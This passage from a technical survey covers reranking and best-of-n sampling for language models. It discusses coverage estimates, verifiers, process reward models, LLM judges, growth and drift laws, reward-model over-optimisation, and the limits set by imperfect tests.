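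| Documents reranked per search | Accuracy, medium reasoning | Seconds per question | Accuracy, high reasoning | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.4% | 9.0 | 51.2% | 184.7 |
| 10 | 48.7% | 11.7 | 54.7% | 175.8 |
| 20 | 54.0% | 16.3 | 59.0% | 168.3 |
| 50 | 58.0% | 60.0 | 63.4% | 150.7 |

The agent was more accurate with medium reasoning and 20 reranked documents than with high reasoning and no reranking, and it took less than a tenth of the time. The number of searches fell by at most 12%, so the gain came mainly from better documents. The comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, because the reranker ran on separate hardware. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin ran each configuration only once, though differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

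They measured cost in tokens as well:

cost = new input + α × cached input + β × output.

Cached input, which the model has already processed, is cheaper to reuse, so α ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Output is more expensive to produce, so β ranged from 3 to 7. By this measure too, medium reasoning with more reranking matched high reasoning with little or none, at a lower cost. Going from 20 to 50 documents brought diminishing returns at the higher levels of reasoning, partly because the reranker worked in overlapping groups of 20 and so processed each of the 50 documents 1.6 times on average.

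A cross-encoder with 0.6 billion parameters gave more accuracy for the compute it used. Reranking 50 documents with it raised the smaller agent's accuracy at high reasoning effort from 41.4% to 52.9%, compared with 56.0% for listwise reranking. Unlike many of the rerankers Jacob and colleagues tested, it kept improving as the list grew, but only up to 50 documents.

### How far the comparison with sampling goes

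Like best-of-n, retrieval and reranking is limited by the candidates it finds and by how well it chooses among them, and the number of candidates determines how much compute it uses. But in search, most of the compute for an extra candidate goes to scoring it, because finding it takes almost none. In best-of-n, a language model has to generate every new sample, which may take far more compute than reranking it, as it did with KIWI22 in translation.

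Retrieved documents are also ranked, unlike random samples, which are all equally likely to be right. The hundredth document from a good retriever is less likely to be relevant than the first, so a longer list fills up with poor candidates, as an n-best list does. The ceiling can still reach 100% if k covers the whole collection, whereas a language model might never produce the right answer, however many samples are drawn.

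A query may have several relevant documents, and the search system returns a ranked list. Ranking the best document second is a small mistake, because the user or search agent will probably still see it. The same mistake discards the best answer in best-of-n, which returns only the top-ranked answer. Majority voting has no direct counterpart in search, since many documents can agree with each other without being relevant to the query.

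Because the documents already exist, a system can also work out in advance which ones are similar. MacAvaney (2026) describes *adaptive reranking*, which uses these similarities to add the neighbours of the highest-scoring documents to the list during reranking. It can find relevant documents even when the first stage returned none, so the retriever's recall is no longer a fixed limit on the final recall.

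## Verifiers and reward models as rerankers for language models

Coverage, or pass@k, limits how much reranking a language model's answers can help, and the actual gain depends on how the reranker scores them. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers built rerankers from human preferences, solutions marked right or wrong, and software tests. Newer systems also use general language models as judges.

### Estimating coverage

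If a model solves a problem with probability p, at least one of k independent samples is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers don't know p, so they draw n samples and count the c correct ones. Putting c/n in place of p gives a result that is too low on average. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, instead use a formula from Chen and colleagues' 2021 work on models that write code:

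pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n samples, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices in which every sample is wrong. The formula therefore gives the share of choices that include at least one right answer.

For example, suppose two of five samples are right and k is 2. Five samples form ten pairs, and the three wrong samples form three pairs, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. Using 2/5 for p would give 1 − 0.6², or 64%, because that calculation allows the same wrong sample to appear twice in a pair. The formula is unbiased, meaning its estimates are neither too high nor too low on average, because each group of k samples is a fair draw from the model.

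Coverage on a test is averaged over its problems, and the ranking of two models by coverage can reverse as k grows. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with three problems. Model A solves them with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and model B with probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With one sample, A averages 53% and B 13%. With 100 samples, A's coverage is about 70% and B's is almost 100%, because A still nearly always fails on the first problem. A model that is more accurate with one sample can therefore be the worse generator for best-of-n.

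### Up to 10,000 samples per problem

Brown and colleagues measured coverage with up to 10,000 samples per problem. Coverage rose from 0.02% to 7.1% for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on competitive programming problems from CodeContests. It rose from 0.27% to 57% for the even smaller Pythia-160M on competition mathematics problems from MATH. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

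For most models and tasks, coverage c grew roughly as

c ≈ exp(a·k^b),

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. A curve of this form through Gemma's two figures has a = −8.5 and b = −0.13, and gives about 0.9% at 100 samples. The fit was poor for some curves, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct's on formal proofs.

The best-known result comes from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and requests from software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time resolved 43% with one attempt. The 56% is an oracle score, meaning that the same tests were used to pick the successful attempt and to grade it. Developers usually don't have such tests for a new bug.

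The price comparison also holds only if someone can tell which of the DeepSeek model's five attempts at each issue worked. Five attempts per issue with that model cost $10.80 in total, and at least one attempt succeeded on 29.6% of the issues. One attempt per issue cost $39 with GPT-4o and resolved 24.0%, while one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and resolved 26.7%.

Brown and colleagues also tested selection without an automatic check. They sampled answers to 128 MATH problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and chose one answer per problem by majority vote, by highest reward model score, or by a vote weighted with those scores. As the number of samples grew from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, 57 points below coverage.

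Majority voting can't select a correct answer that the generator rarely gives, but a good reward model could. To check whether there were valid solutions for a reward model to select, Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer. The reasoning was valid in 96 of them, so few were lucky guesses. They did not check MATH solutions this way, and guesses may account for part of Pythia's 57% because they graded only the final answer.

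A better scorer can gain more from a large sample, as OpenAI's learned scoring function did with o1's 1,000 answers to each AIME problem.

### Rerankers from 2020 to 2023

The early rerankers are now of historical interest, since researchers tested them on much weaker generators than today's, but the methods for building them are still used.

#### Reward models trained on human preferences

No program can check whether a summary is good. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore trained a model to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. They collected almost 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a language model that could already write summaries and added a layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. Training minimised the average of

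−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where y₁ is the summary that the person preferred and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If the preferred summary scores one point higher, the model gives a 73% probability to the person's choice. If it scores three points higher, the probability is 95%. Only differences between scores matter in training, so people never have to rate a summary on a fixed scale.

The labels were noisy. The hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. A reward model trained on such data learns an average of people's preferences, including any preference for longer summaries.

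A reward model can serve as a reranker, but Stiennon and colleagues got their main result by using one in reinforcement learning. People preferred the resulting 1.3B model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only on examples. The training penalized moving too far from the original model, partly because the reward model had not been trained on unusual summaries and might score them wrongly. Best-of-n doesn't change the generator, so it doesn't need this penalty to keep the generator close to the original, but selecting from many samples can still favor unusual summaries.

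#### Verifiers trained on right and wrong solutions

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 math word problems, and used it to train a verifier. They first trained a generator on the problems, then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and marked a solution correct if its final answer was right. This didn't require human judges because the answers were already known. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these marks. For each new problem, the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest predicted chance of being correct.

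Cobbe and colleagues stopped training the generator after two passes through the data. With more training, its single best answer kept improving, but its coverage with 100 samples fell because the solutions became too similar. The verifier made a prediction after every token, which worked better in the end than one prediction for the finished solution. They suggest that predicting at every token encouraged the verifier to judge the reasoning and not just memorise final answers.

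With the full training set, a 6B generator and a 6B verifier slightly beat a single answer from a fine-tuned 175B model. With small training sets, verifiers did not help. The 6B system also used more compute at inference. Compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so generating 100 samples from the 6B model takes over three times as much compute as generating one from the 175B model, and scoring them about doubles that.

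A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, perhaps because the verifier relied on fairly crude signs of a bad solution. Accuracy rose up to 400 samples and then fell, because the verifier gave some wrong solutions high scores. Taking a vote among the top-ranked solutions improved the results further, and worked best with the top three to five of 100 samples or about the top 30 of 3,200.

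Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. *TinyGSM* (2023) exceeded 80% with a 1.3B-parameter model and a separate verifier. Training on synthetic problems with solutions written by GPT-3.5 raised the model's accuracy from 44.6% to 68.2%, and the verifier raised it to 81.5%. The synthetic data contributed more than the verifier, but the verifier removed about two-fifths of the remaining errors.

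#### Tests and clusters of programs

A system can check a program by running it. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) describes AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that sampled up to a million programs for each competition problem and could submit ten. To vary the programs, the system asked for half in Python and half in C++, and added random topic labels and difficulty ratings to the problem.

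A problem statement usually includes a few example inputs with their correct outputs. AlphaCode ran every program on these examples and discarded the roughly 99% that failed. No program passed on about one problem in ten, but tens of thousands passed on many others, so the system needed another way to choose among them.

AlphaCode used a separately trained model to write new test inputs. The model did not supply the correct outputs, so these inputs could not show which programs were right. But programs that gave the same outputs on all of them were probably doing the same thing, so AlphaCode grouped them into a cluster. It then submitted one program from each of the ten largest clusters. This works like a majority vote on what programs do, except that it selects the ten most common behaviors instead of one.

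The table gives the share of validation problems that AlphaCode's 41B model solved with ten submissions, as reported by Li and colleagues.

| Programs per problem | Filtering only | Filtering and clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% |

With clustering, 100,000 programs did as well as a million without it. On the separate test set, clustering gave a smaller gain, from 27.7% to 29.6% with 100,000 programs. In ten simulated contests, the system's average rank was just below the middle of the human field.

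Tests can reject correct programs as well as accept some incorrect ones. Brown and colleagues ran the solutions that CodeContests lists as correct and found that on 35 of 122 problems, at least one solution failed the tests. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave different results when run again on the same program.

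#### Reward models that score each step

Cobbe's verifier was trained only on whether each solution's final answer was right. That label doesn't show where the mistake in a wrong solution is, and a solution with bad reasoning can still reach the right answer by luck. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) therefore paid people to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, all written by a model based on GPT-4.

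The resulting *process reward model* predicts the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.08, so one clear error is enough to rule out a solution.

Lightman and colleagues used a process reward model to choose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, which solved 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH. A reward model trained only on final answers did slightly better than a majority vote, and the process reward model did much better than both. Its lead grew with the number of samples. They also tested the rerankers on recent exams that the generator could not have seen in training, with 100 samples per problem. The table gives their results. AP exams are taken by American high school students, and the AMC is a mathematics contest.

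| Exam | Problems | Majority vote | Trained on final answers | Trained on steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The reward model trained on final answers beat majority voting overall only because it did better on the contest problems. Majority voting did better on all three AP exams, where the generator's most common answer was usually right. The step-level reward model beat both methods on the contest problems and on the AP exams.

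The comparison of the two reward models was not quite fair because their training sets differed. Labellers had mostly seen convincing wrong solutions, which are more useful for training a reward model than obvious mistakes. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which their large reward model supplied the labels and everything else was equal. Step labels again gave the best results for every amount of training data.

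Scoring each step takes more computation, especially with newer verifiers that write out their reasoning about every step. *GICA* (Amiri, V and colleagues) reduces this computation by using the scores so far to decide what to check next, much as Bayesian optimisation did for translation reranking. On three mathematics tests, the method was as accurate as checking every step of every solution. It needed 4.6 times fewer verifier calls than competing methods of the same kind.

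### Reward models in many languages

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming in English. In *Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation*, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) tested best-of-n on open-ended requests in nine languages, including Hindi, Telugu and Turkish. They drew up to 100 answers from six models. Gemini 2.0 Flash then compared the chosen answer with a single sample, and the score was the chosen answer's share of wins minus its share of losses.

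A 2B reward model gave the largest improvement, about 35 points for two Llama models, even though its preference data were entirely in English. Gains appeared with five samples and levelled off at around 25 for most models. Choosing the answer with the highest probability under a language model also helped on these requests. On a second set, mostly programming and mathematics, only the reward models gave consistent gains. Choosing by probability sometimes made the answers worse there, since fluent wording is a fair sign of quality in a conversation but not in a proof.

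Llama 3.1 8B with a reward model still lost more often than it won against one answer from Llama 3.3 70B, so sampling did not make up for the difference in model size. Part of the gap may come from better training, since the 70B model was a later release. Another language model judged all of the results, and Gupta and Srikumar did not check them with human readers.

### Language models as judges

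A general language model can score candidates without special training. The simplest method is to ask it for a mark from 1 to 5, but many candidates then get the same mark. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li et al., 2026) instead averages the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives 5 a probability of 0.6 and 4 a probability of 0.4, the score is 4.6, and if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 4.9. Taking only the most likely mark would give 5 in both cases.

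In one of their examples, a judge compares two attempts to speed up a database query, only one of which included a proper check that the new query gave the same results as the old one. In 100 repeated evaluations, the ordinary judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times, so breaking ties at random would have made it right 56% of the time. Using the probabilities raised this to 69%, and a scale of 20 marks raised it to 77%.

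The system also averages eight evaluations on each of three criteria: whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether the output is right, and whether the logs show errors. To avoid comparing every pair of candidates, it first compares each candidate with two others, then compares every candidate with the few that did best. With 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of 190.

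The table gives Kwok and colleagues' results on two tests of agents, which work through a task in many steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge in both tests.

| Test | Candidates | Average candidate | Chosen by the judge | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 from GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 each from three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The judge closed 38% of the gap between an average candidate and the oracle on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench. The 3.4-point gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to only about three of its 89 tasks. On SWE-bench, always using Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three models, would have given 76.8%, only 1.4 points less than selecting with the judge.

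Notably, an older and smaller model improved GPT-5.5's results. But each comparison used 24 evaluations, so the first round alone took 120 evaluations per Terminal-Bench task, and the smaller model had to read two long records of an agent's work for each one.

### Eight attempts from a smaller model

Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, tested whether repeated attempts by a small model could replace a larger model when memory is limited. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models from 2024. The small models made eight attempts at each problem and the 32B model made one. The system ran the eight programs on tests supplied with the problem and, among those that passed, returned the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Separate hidden tests measured whether the returned program was correct. The table gives their reported accuracy.

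| Benchmark | 3B, 8 attempts | 7B, 8 attempts | 14B, 8 attempts | 32B, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 74.2% | 77.8% | 79.4% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 87.5% | 89.4% | 89.5% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.8% | 27.5% | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 58.2% | 62.7% | 66.3% | 56.6% |

The 7B model almost matched the 32B model on MBPP+ and beat it on the other three benchmarks, although its lead on LiveCodeBench was less than one problem out of 175. The 7B model used about a quarter of the memory and was 1.3 to 5.9 times faster on an Nvidia B200 chip.

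Eight attempts can be faster than one because of how the hardware works. To produce a token, the chip must read all of the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Once it has read them, it can use them for several samples at the same time. In a simple model, one step for B samples takes

max(bP / β, 2BP / F)

seconds, where P is the number of parameters, b is the number of bytes per parameter, β is the memory speed in bytes per second, and F is the number of arithmetic operations per second. Extra samples add no time until the second term becomes larger than the first, at about 295 samples on an Nvidia H100. Real systems have other delays. On MBPP+, eight attempts with the 7B model took 1.73 times as long as one.

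This advantage applies mainly to a computer with a single user, since a busy data centre fills the spare capacity with other users' requests. It also shrinks as the number of attempts rises. On two Apple laptop chips, every small model that needed at most four attempts to match the 14B model was faster than it. The 3B model needed 16 attempts on LiveCodeBench and was slower.

The comparison favours the small models in two ways. They could use the supplied tests, while the 32B model made a single attempt without them. That attempt was also a random sample at temperature 0.8, which is an easy baseline to beat, like the one Tan and colleagues used in translation. The results therefore show that a small model with tests can replace one ordinary answer from a larger model, but not that it is better when both can use the tests.

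#### When the model writes its own tests

Many programming tasks come without tests, so Galanti and colleagues had the 7B model, compressed to a quarter of its normal precision, write tests itself. The selection method CodeT grouped programs that passed the same tests and favoured groups with many programs and many passed tests.

| Benchmark | 7B, 1 attempt | 7B, 50 attempts, own tests | 7B, 50 attempts, supplied tests | 32B, 1 attempt |
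|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 71.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.0% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.1% | 28.0% | 31.4% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% | 56.6% |

The model's own tests always helped, but on BigCodeBench they improved scores by only a third as much as the supplied tests did. To find out why, Galanti and colleagues increased the number of attempts to 500 and calculated the best score that any selection method could reach using only the results of the model's tests. CodeT fell 4.3 to 7.7 points short of this limit. The limit was 5.4 to 18.6 points below coverage, because some correct programs passed and failed exactly the same tests as incorrect ones.

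Uninformative tests did the most harm on BigCodeBench, so better tests would help more there than a better way of counting the results. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of the problems had no correct program among the 500, so no reranker could have solved them.

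## How the gain grows with more samples, and what stops it

Each extra sample from a model tends to help less than the one before, and with an imperfect reranker, extra samples can eventually make the output worse. The slowdown follows from basic probability. Whether the output gets worse depends on the kind of mistakes the reranker makes.

### The basic growth law

Assume that the scores of a generator's samples follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and measure them in standard deviations from the average. The chance that one sample scores above z falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). Among n samples, the best score tends to lie near the level that one sample in n exceeds. Setting e^(−z²/2) equal to 1/n gives

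z = √(2 ln n).

According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the expected best score never exceeds this value and approaches it as n grows. The formula is too high for small n. With 16 samples, it gives 2.35 standard deviations, while the exact figure is 1.77.

Users care about true quality, which the score only partly reflects. If the score S and the quality Q are jointly normal with a correlation of ρ, then

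Q = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) E,

where E is noise unrelated to the score. Picking the highest score raises S but leaves the average of E at zero. The expected gain in true quality is therefore ρ times the expected best score.

| Samples | √(2 ln n) | Expected best score | True gain if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 2.35 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
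| 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.85 | 1.93 |

With ρ = 0.5, the gain is about 0.9 standard deviations for 16 samples and 1.6 for 1,000, so drawing about sixty times as many samples doesn't quite double the gain. Improving the reranker can achieve the same gain with less compute. A reranker with a correlation of 0.6 gains as much from 16 samples as one with a correlation of 0.5 gains from about 36.

A perfect reranker would gain the full expected best score, so the selection gap is (1 − ρ) times that score. With ρ = 0.5, the gap grows from 0.88 standard deviations at 16 samples to 1.62 at 1,000, even though the reranker is no less accurate. Brown's team saw the gap widen in this way on mathematics problems. The sign that a reranker copes badly with long lists is therefore a fall in true quality, not a widening gap alone.

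### Drift from the generator

Selection changes how likely a user is to see each output. Researchers measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They take the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the generator, then average over the outputs that best-of-n returns.

To calculate it, let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score lower than a given output. For one random sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, the density of u is nuⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives

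KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives a drift of 1.8 for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 8.2 for 10,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that these values are upper bounds, and the true drift can be lower. If a generator has only two equally likely outputs, the best of 1,000 samples is almost certain to be the better one. That output's probability has only doubled, so the drift is about ln 2, or 0.7, rather than 5.9.

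Drift also limits how much any method can gain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if quality is normally distributed, a method with a drift of K can raise average quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Best-of-1,000 with a perfect reranker gains 3.24 standard deviations, and the limit for its drift is 3.44, so no method could gain much more without drifting further from the generator.

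### The chance of returning a bad answer

For tasks where each answer is either acceptable or unacceptable, Farinhas, Li and Martins (2024), in *Reranking Laws for Language Generation*, worked out how quickly the chance of returning an unacceptable answer falls as the number of samples N grows. Let ε be the chance that a single sample is unacceptable, and assume at first that samples are independent. A perfect reranker then fails only if every sample is unacceptable, which has probability ε^N, while picking a sample at random fails with probability ε.

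For rerankers in between, they used the Mallows model, a standard probability distribution over rankings. It starts from the true ranking and makes another ranking less likely the more swaps of neighbouring candidates separate the two. Each swap multiplies the probability by e^(−λ), a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for better rerankers. At e^(−λ) = 0.5, the reranker puts the best candidate first about half the time, the second best a quarter of the time and the third best an eighth of the time. The chance of failure is

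([e^(−λ)(1 − ε) + ε]^N − e^(−λN)) / (1 − e^(−λN)).

With ε = 0.3 and eight samples, the Mallows reranker fails (0.65⁸ − 0.5⁸) / (1 − 0.5⁸), or 2.8%, of the time, while a perfect reranker would fail 0.007% of the time. Both error rates shrink exponentially, but when the list is long, each new sample multiplies the Mallows reranker's error by about 0.65 and the perfect reranker's by 0.3. The Mallows reranker therefore does about as well as a perfect one would with a generator that is wrong 65% of the time.

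A reranker can be better than random and still leave some error, however many samples it has. Farinhas and colleagues give the example of a reranker that picks candidates in proportion to a weight, which is N for the best of N candidates, N − 1 for the second best, and so on down to 1 for the worst. As N grows, its error approaches ε². With ε = 0.3, the error never falls below 9%, which is the error of a perfect choice between two samples. This reranker spreads its choices over the whole list, so a longer list adds bad candidates it might pick along with good ones. The Mallows reranker nearly always picks from the top few places, whatever the length of the list.

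#### Why mixed problems slow the decline

Exponential decay also requires every problem to be equally hard. If a model fails half the time on every problem, a perfect reranker with ten samples fails on 0.5^10 of them, or 0.1%. If the failure rates are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average is still one half, but the share of problems the reranker fails on with N samples is the average of τ^N over all failure rates τ, which is 1/(N + 1). That is 9% with ten samples and still 1% with 100.

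The first few samples solve the easy problems, so most of the remaining failures are on hard problems, where another sample rarely helps. Farinhas and colleagues model this mix of easy and hard problems with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They prove that under this model the error falls as a power law, N^(−β), where N is the number of samples and β is one of the distribution's two parameters.

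They fitted this model to two tasks. In the first, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote 200 programs for each of 400 short Python problems. The fitted β was 0.31, which means that halving a perfect reranker's error eventually takes about nine times as many samples. In the second, TowerInstruct 13B translated medical texts. There β was 0.46, so halving the error eventually takes about four and a half times as many. The curves, fitted on development data, also matched separate test data reasonably well, though the match was looser for the perfect reranker on code.

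In the translation test, MBR decoding failed less often than quality estimation, but metric interference probably favoured it. Farinhas and colleagues counted a translation as a failure if it scored below 0.85 on COMET-22, which MBR decoding also used to compare candidates.

Under the power law, the error still falls to zero, because the fitted distribution contains no impossible problems. Real tests contain some problems that are impossible in practice for a given model. In *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026), a 1B Llama model scored near zero on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics exams however many samples the system drew.

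### Over-optimisation

So far, the gain slows with more samples but never reverses. It can reverse if the highest scores are less closely linked to quality, as they were when COMET-QE chose translations and when Jacob's rerankers moved irrelevant documents to the top. Measuring the reversal requires many reliable quality judgements, which are expensive to collect from people.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A proxy then chose among answers from a generator with 1.2 billion parameters, and they took the gold model's score for the chosen answer as its true quality.

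As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for best-of-n was

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are numbers fitted for each proxy. Because d grows roughly as √(ln n), the first part, αd, has the same shape as the basic growth law. The second part, βd², is the loss from over-optimisation. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β, and is back to zero at twice that distance.

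For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.90 for 16 samples, peaks at 1.00 for about 150, and drops to 0.81 for 10,000, so 16 samples give better answers than 10,000. The decline is slow because drift grows only with the logarithm of n. Losing the whole gain would take more than 20 million samples.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a higher peak and a smaller β. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Replacing the generator with a 6B model reduced the gain from selection because its answers were already better, but the peak came at almost the same drift.

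They also trained the generator against the same proxies by reinforcement learning. This required much more drift than best-of-n for the same improvement, and the gold score again rose and then fell. Over-optimisation is therefore a general risk of relying on a learned score and is not specific to sampling.

#### Two kinds of error in the score

Gao and colleagues distinguish two main causes. The first is ordinary noise, which makes the gain smaller than the score suggests. If the noise is normally distributed, true quality still rises with the score, as in the growth law. The second is that selection eventually reaches outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, because that was true in its training data, and then give its highest scores to answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues attribute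 most of the decline to the second cause.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that the gain can reverse even when all scores are normally distributed. The outcome depends on whether right or wrong answers produce more of the very highest scores. For example, suppose a model is right half the time, and its right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, while its wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. Of the answers that score above 1, 62% are right. Above 5, wrong answers outnumber right ones by nearly 200 to 1, because their scores are more spread out. The top-scoring answer would therefore usually be right with a few samples but wrong with very many, even though the reward model gives right answers higher scores on average.

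#### More preference data

Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's experiment with newer models. A 70B Llama-based reward model supplied the gold scores, the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the generator wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. They varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the gain at the best n for each M.

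The peak gain grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. M and √M fitted much worse, though ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. In the paper's theory, data and samples have to grow together because once the drift exceeds about ln M, the comparisons contain no more information about which outputs are best, so further selection can't improve true quality. Since drift grows with ln n, where n is the number of samples, the largest useful n grows at most in proportion to M.

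Both experiments used a reward model as the final judge. Gao and colleagues point out that human labels can differ from what people really want, and neither experiment measures that further error.

### Tests that pass wrong programs

A pass-or-fail verifier has a simpler limit. If a system returns the first program that passes its tests, more attempts raise the chance that some program passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct. The same was true of the imperfect checker in the earlier example.

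In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. They used the original tests as the verifier, then checked which passing programs were correct with the much larger sets of hidden tests from the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Even with unlimited attempts, accuracy can't exceed the share of passing programs that are correct.

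Weaker models had a lower ceiling because more of their passing programs were wrong. For some, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so they could never match GPT-4o by sampling, however cheap their samples were.

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are best when a wrong program does harm. They gave 1 point for a correct program, nothing if no program passed, and a penalty of up to 8 points for a wrong program that passed. Even when computation was free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. With a high enough penalty, the best number for a weak model was zero.

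The reason is that problems still unsolved after several attempts are mostly hard ones, and on those a passing program is more likely to be wrong. For example, if a model solves an easy problem 80% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time, and the tests pass one wrong program in 20, then a passing program is right 99% of the time on the easy problem but only 17% on the hard one. If a wrong program loses 1 point, the average reward is 0.38 with one attempt and peaks at 0.43 with two. It falls to 0.17 with 50 attempts, because by then the system almost always submits a program for the hard problem and that program is usually wrong.

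These results depend on the quality of the tests. Stroebl and colleagues found that a subset of problems with poor tests caused most of the effect. The limit also applies only if the system treats all passing programs alike. AlphaCode grouped them by behaviour and Galanti's system compared their log-probabilities, so both could in principle do better. A proof checker has no such limit, because a proof that passes is correct.

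#### Right answers with wrong reasoning

In mathematics, a check of the final answer can pass a solution whose reasoning is wrong. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions step by step for skipped steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. Llama and Qwen models generated the solutions to problems from MATH, AIME and an olympiad-level collection.

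All the models produced flawed solutions with correct answers, at every difficulty level. Best-of-n, weighted voting and guided search all failed to remove them. Coverage was affected most, because a problem counts as solved if even one of many samples reaches the correct answer by luck. Language models, including GPT-4o, were also poor at finding the flaws, so a system could not simply use one to filter the solutions.

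Brown's team had found few such flaws, but they had used easier school problems. The flaws don't matter to someone who needs only the numerical answer, but they make coverage measured this way unreliable for producing proofs or training data for another model.

### Is best-of-n statistically suboptimal?

If selecting the highest score is risky, another way of using the same scores might be better. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that in one sense it is. They measure the reward model's error ε as the typical difference between its score and the true reward on the generator's outputs. They then compare the expected true reward of best-of-n with that of a better model. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

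C/n + √n × ε,

where C is larger if the better model relies on outputs that the generator rarely produces.

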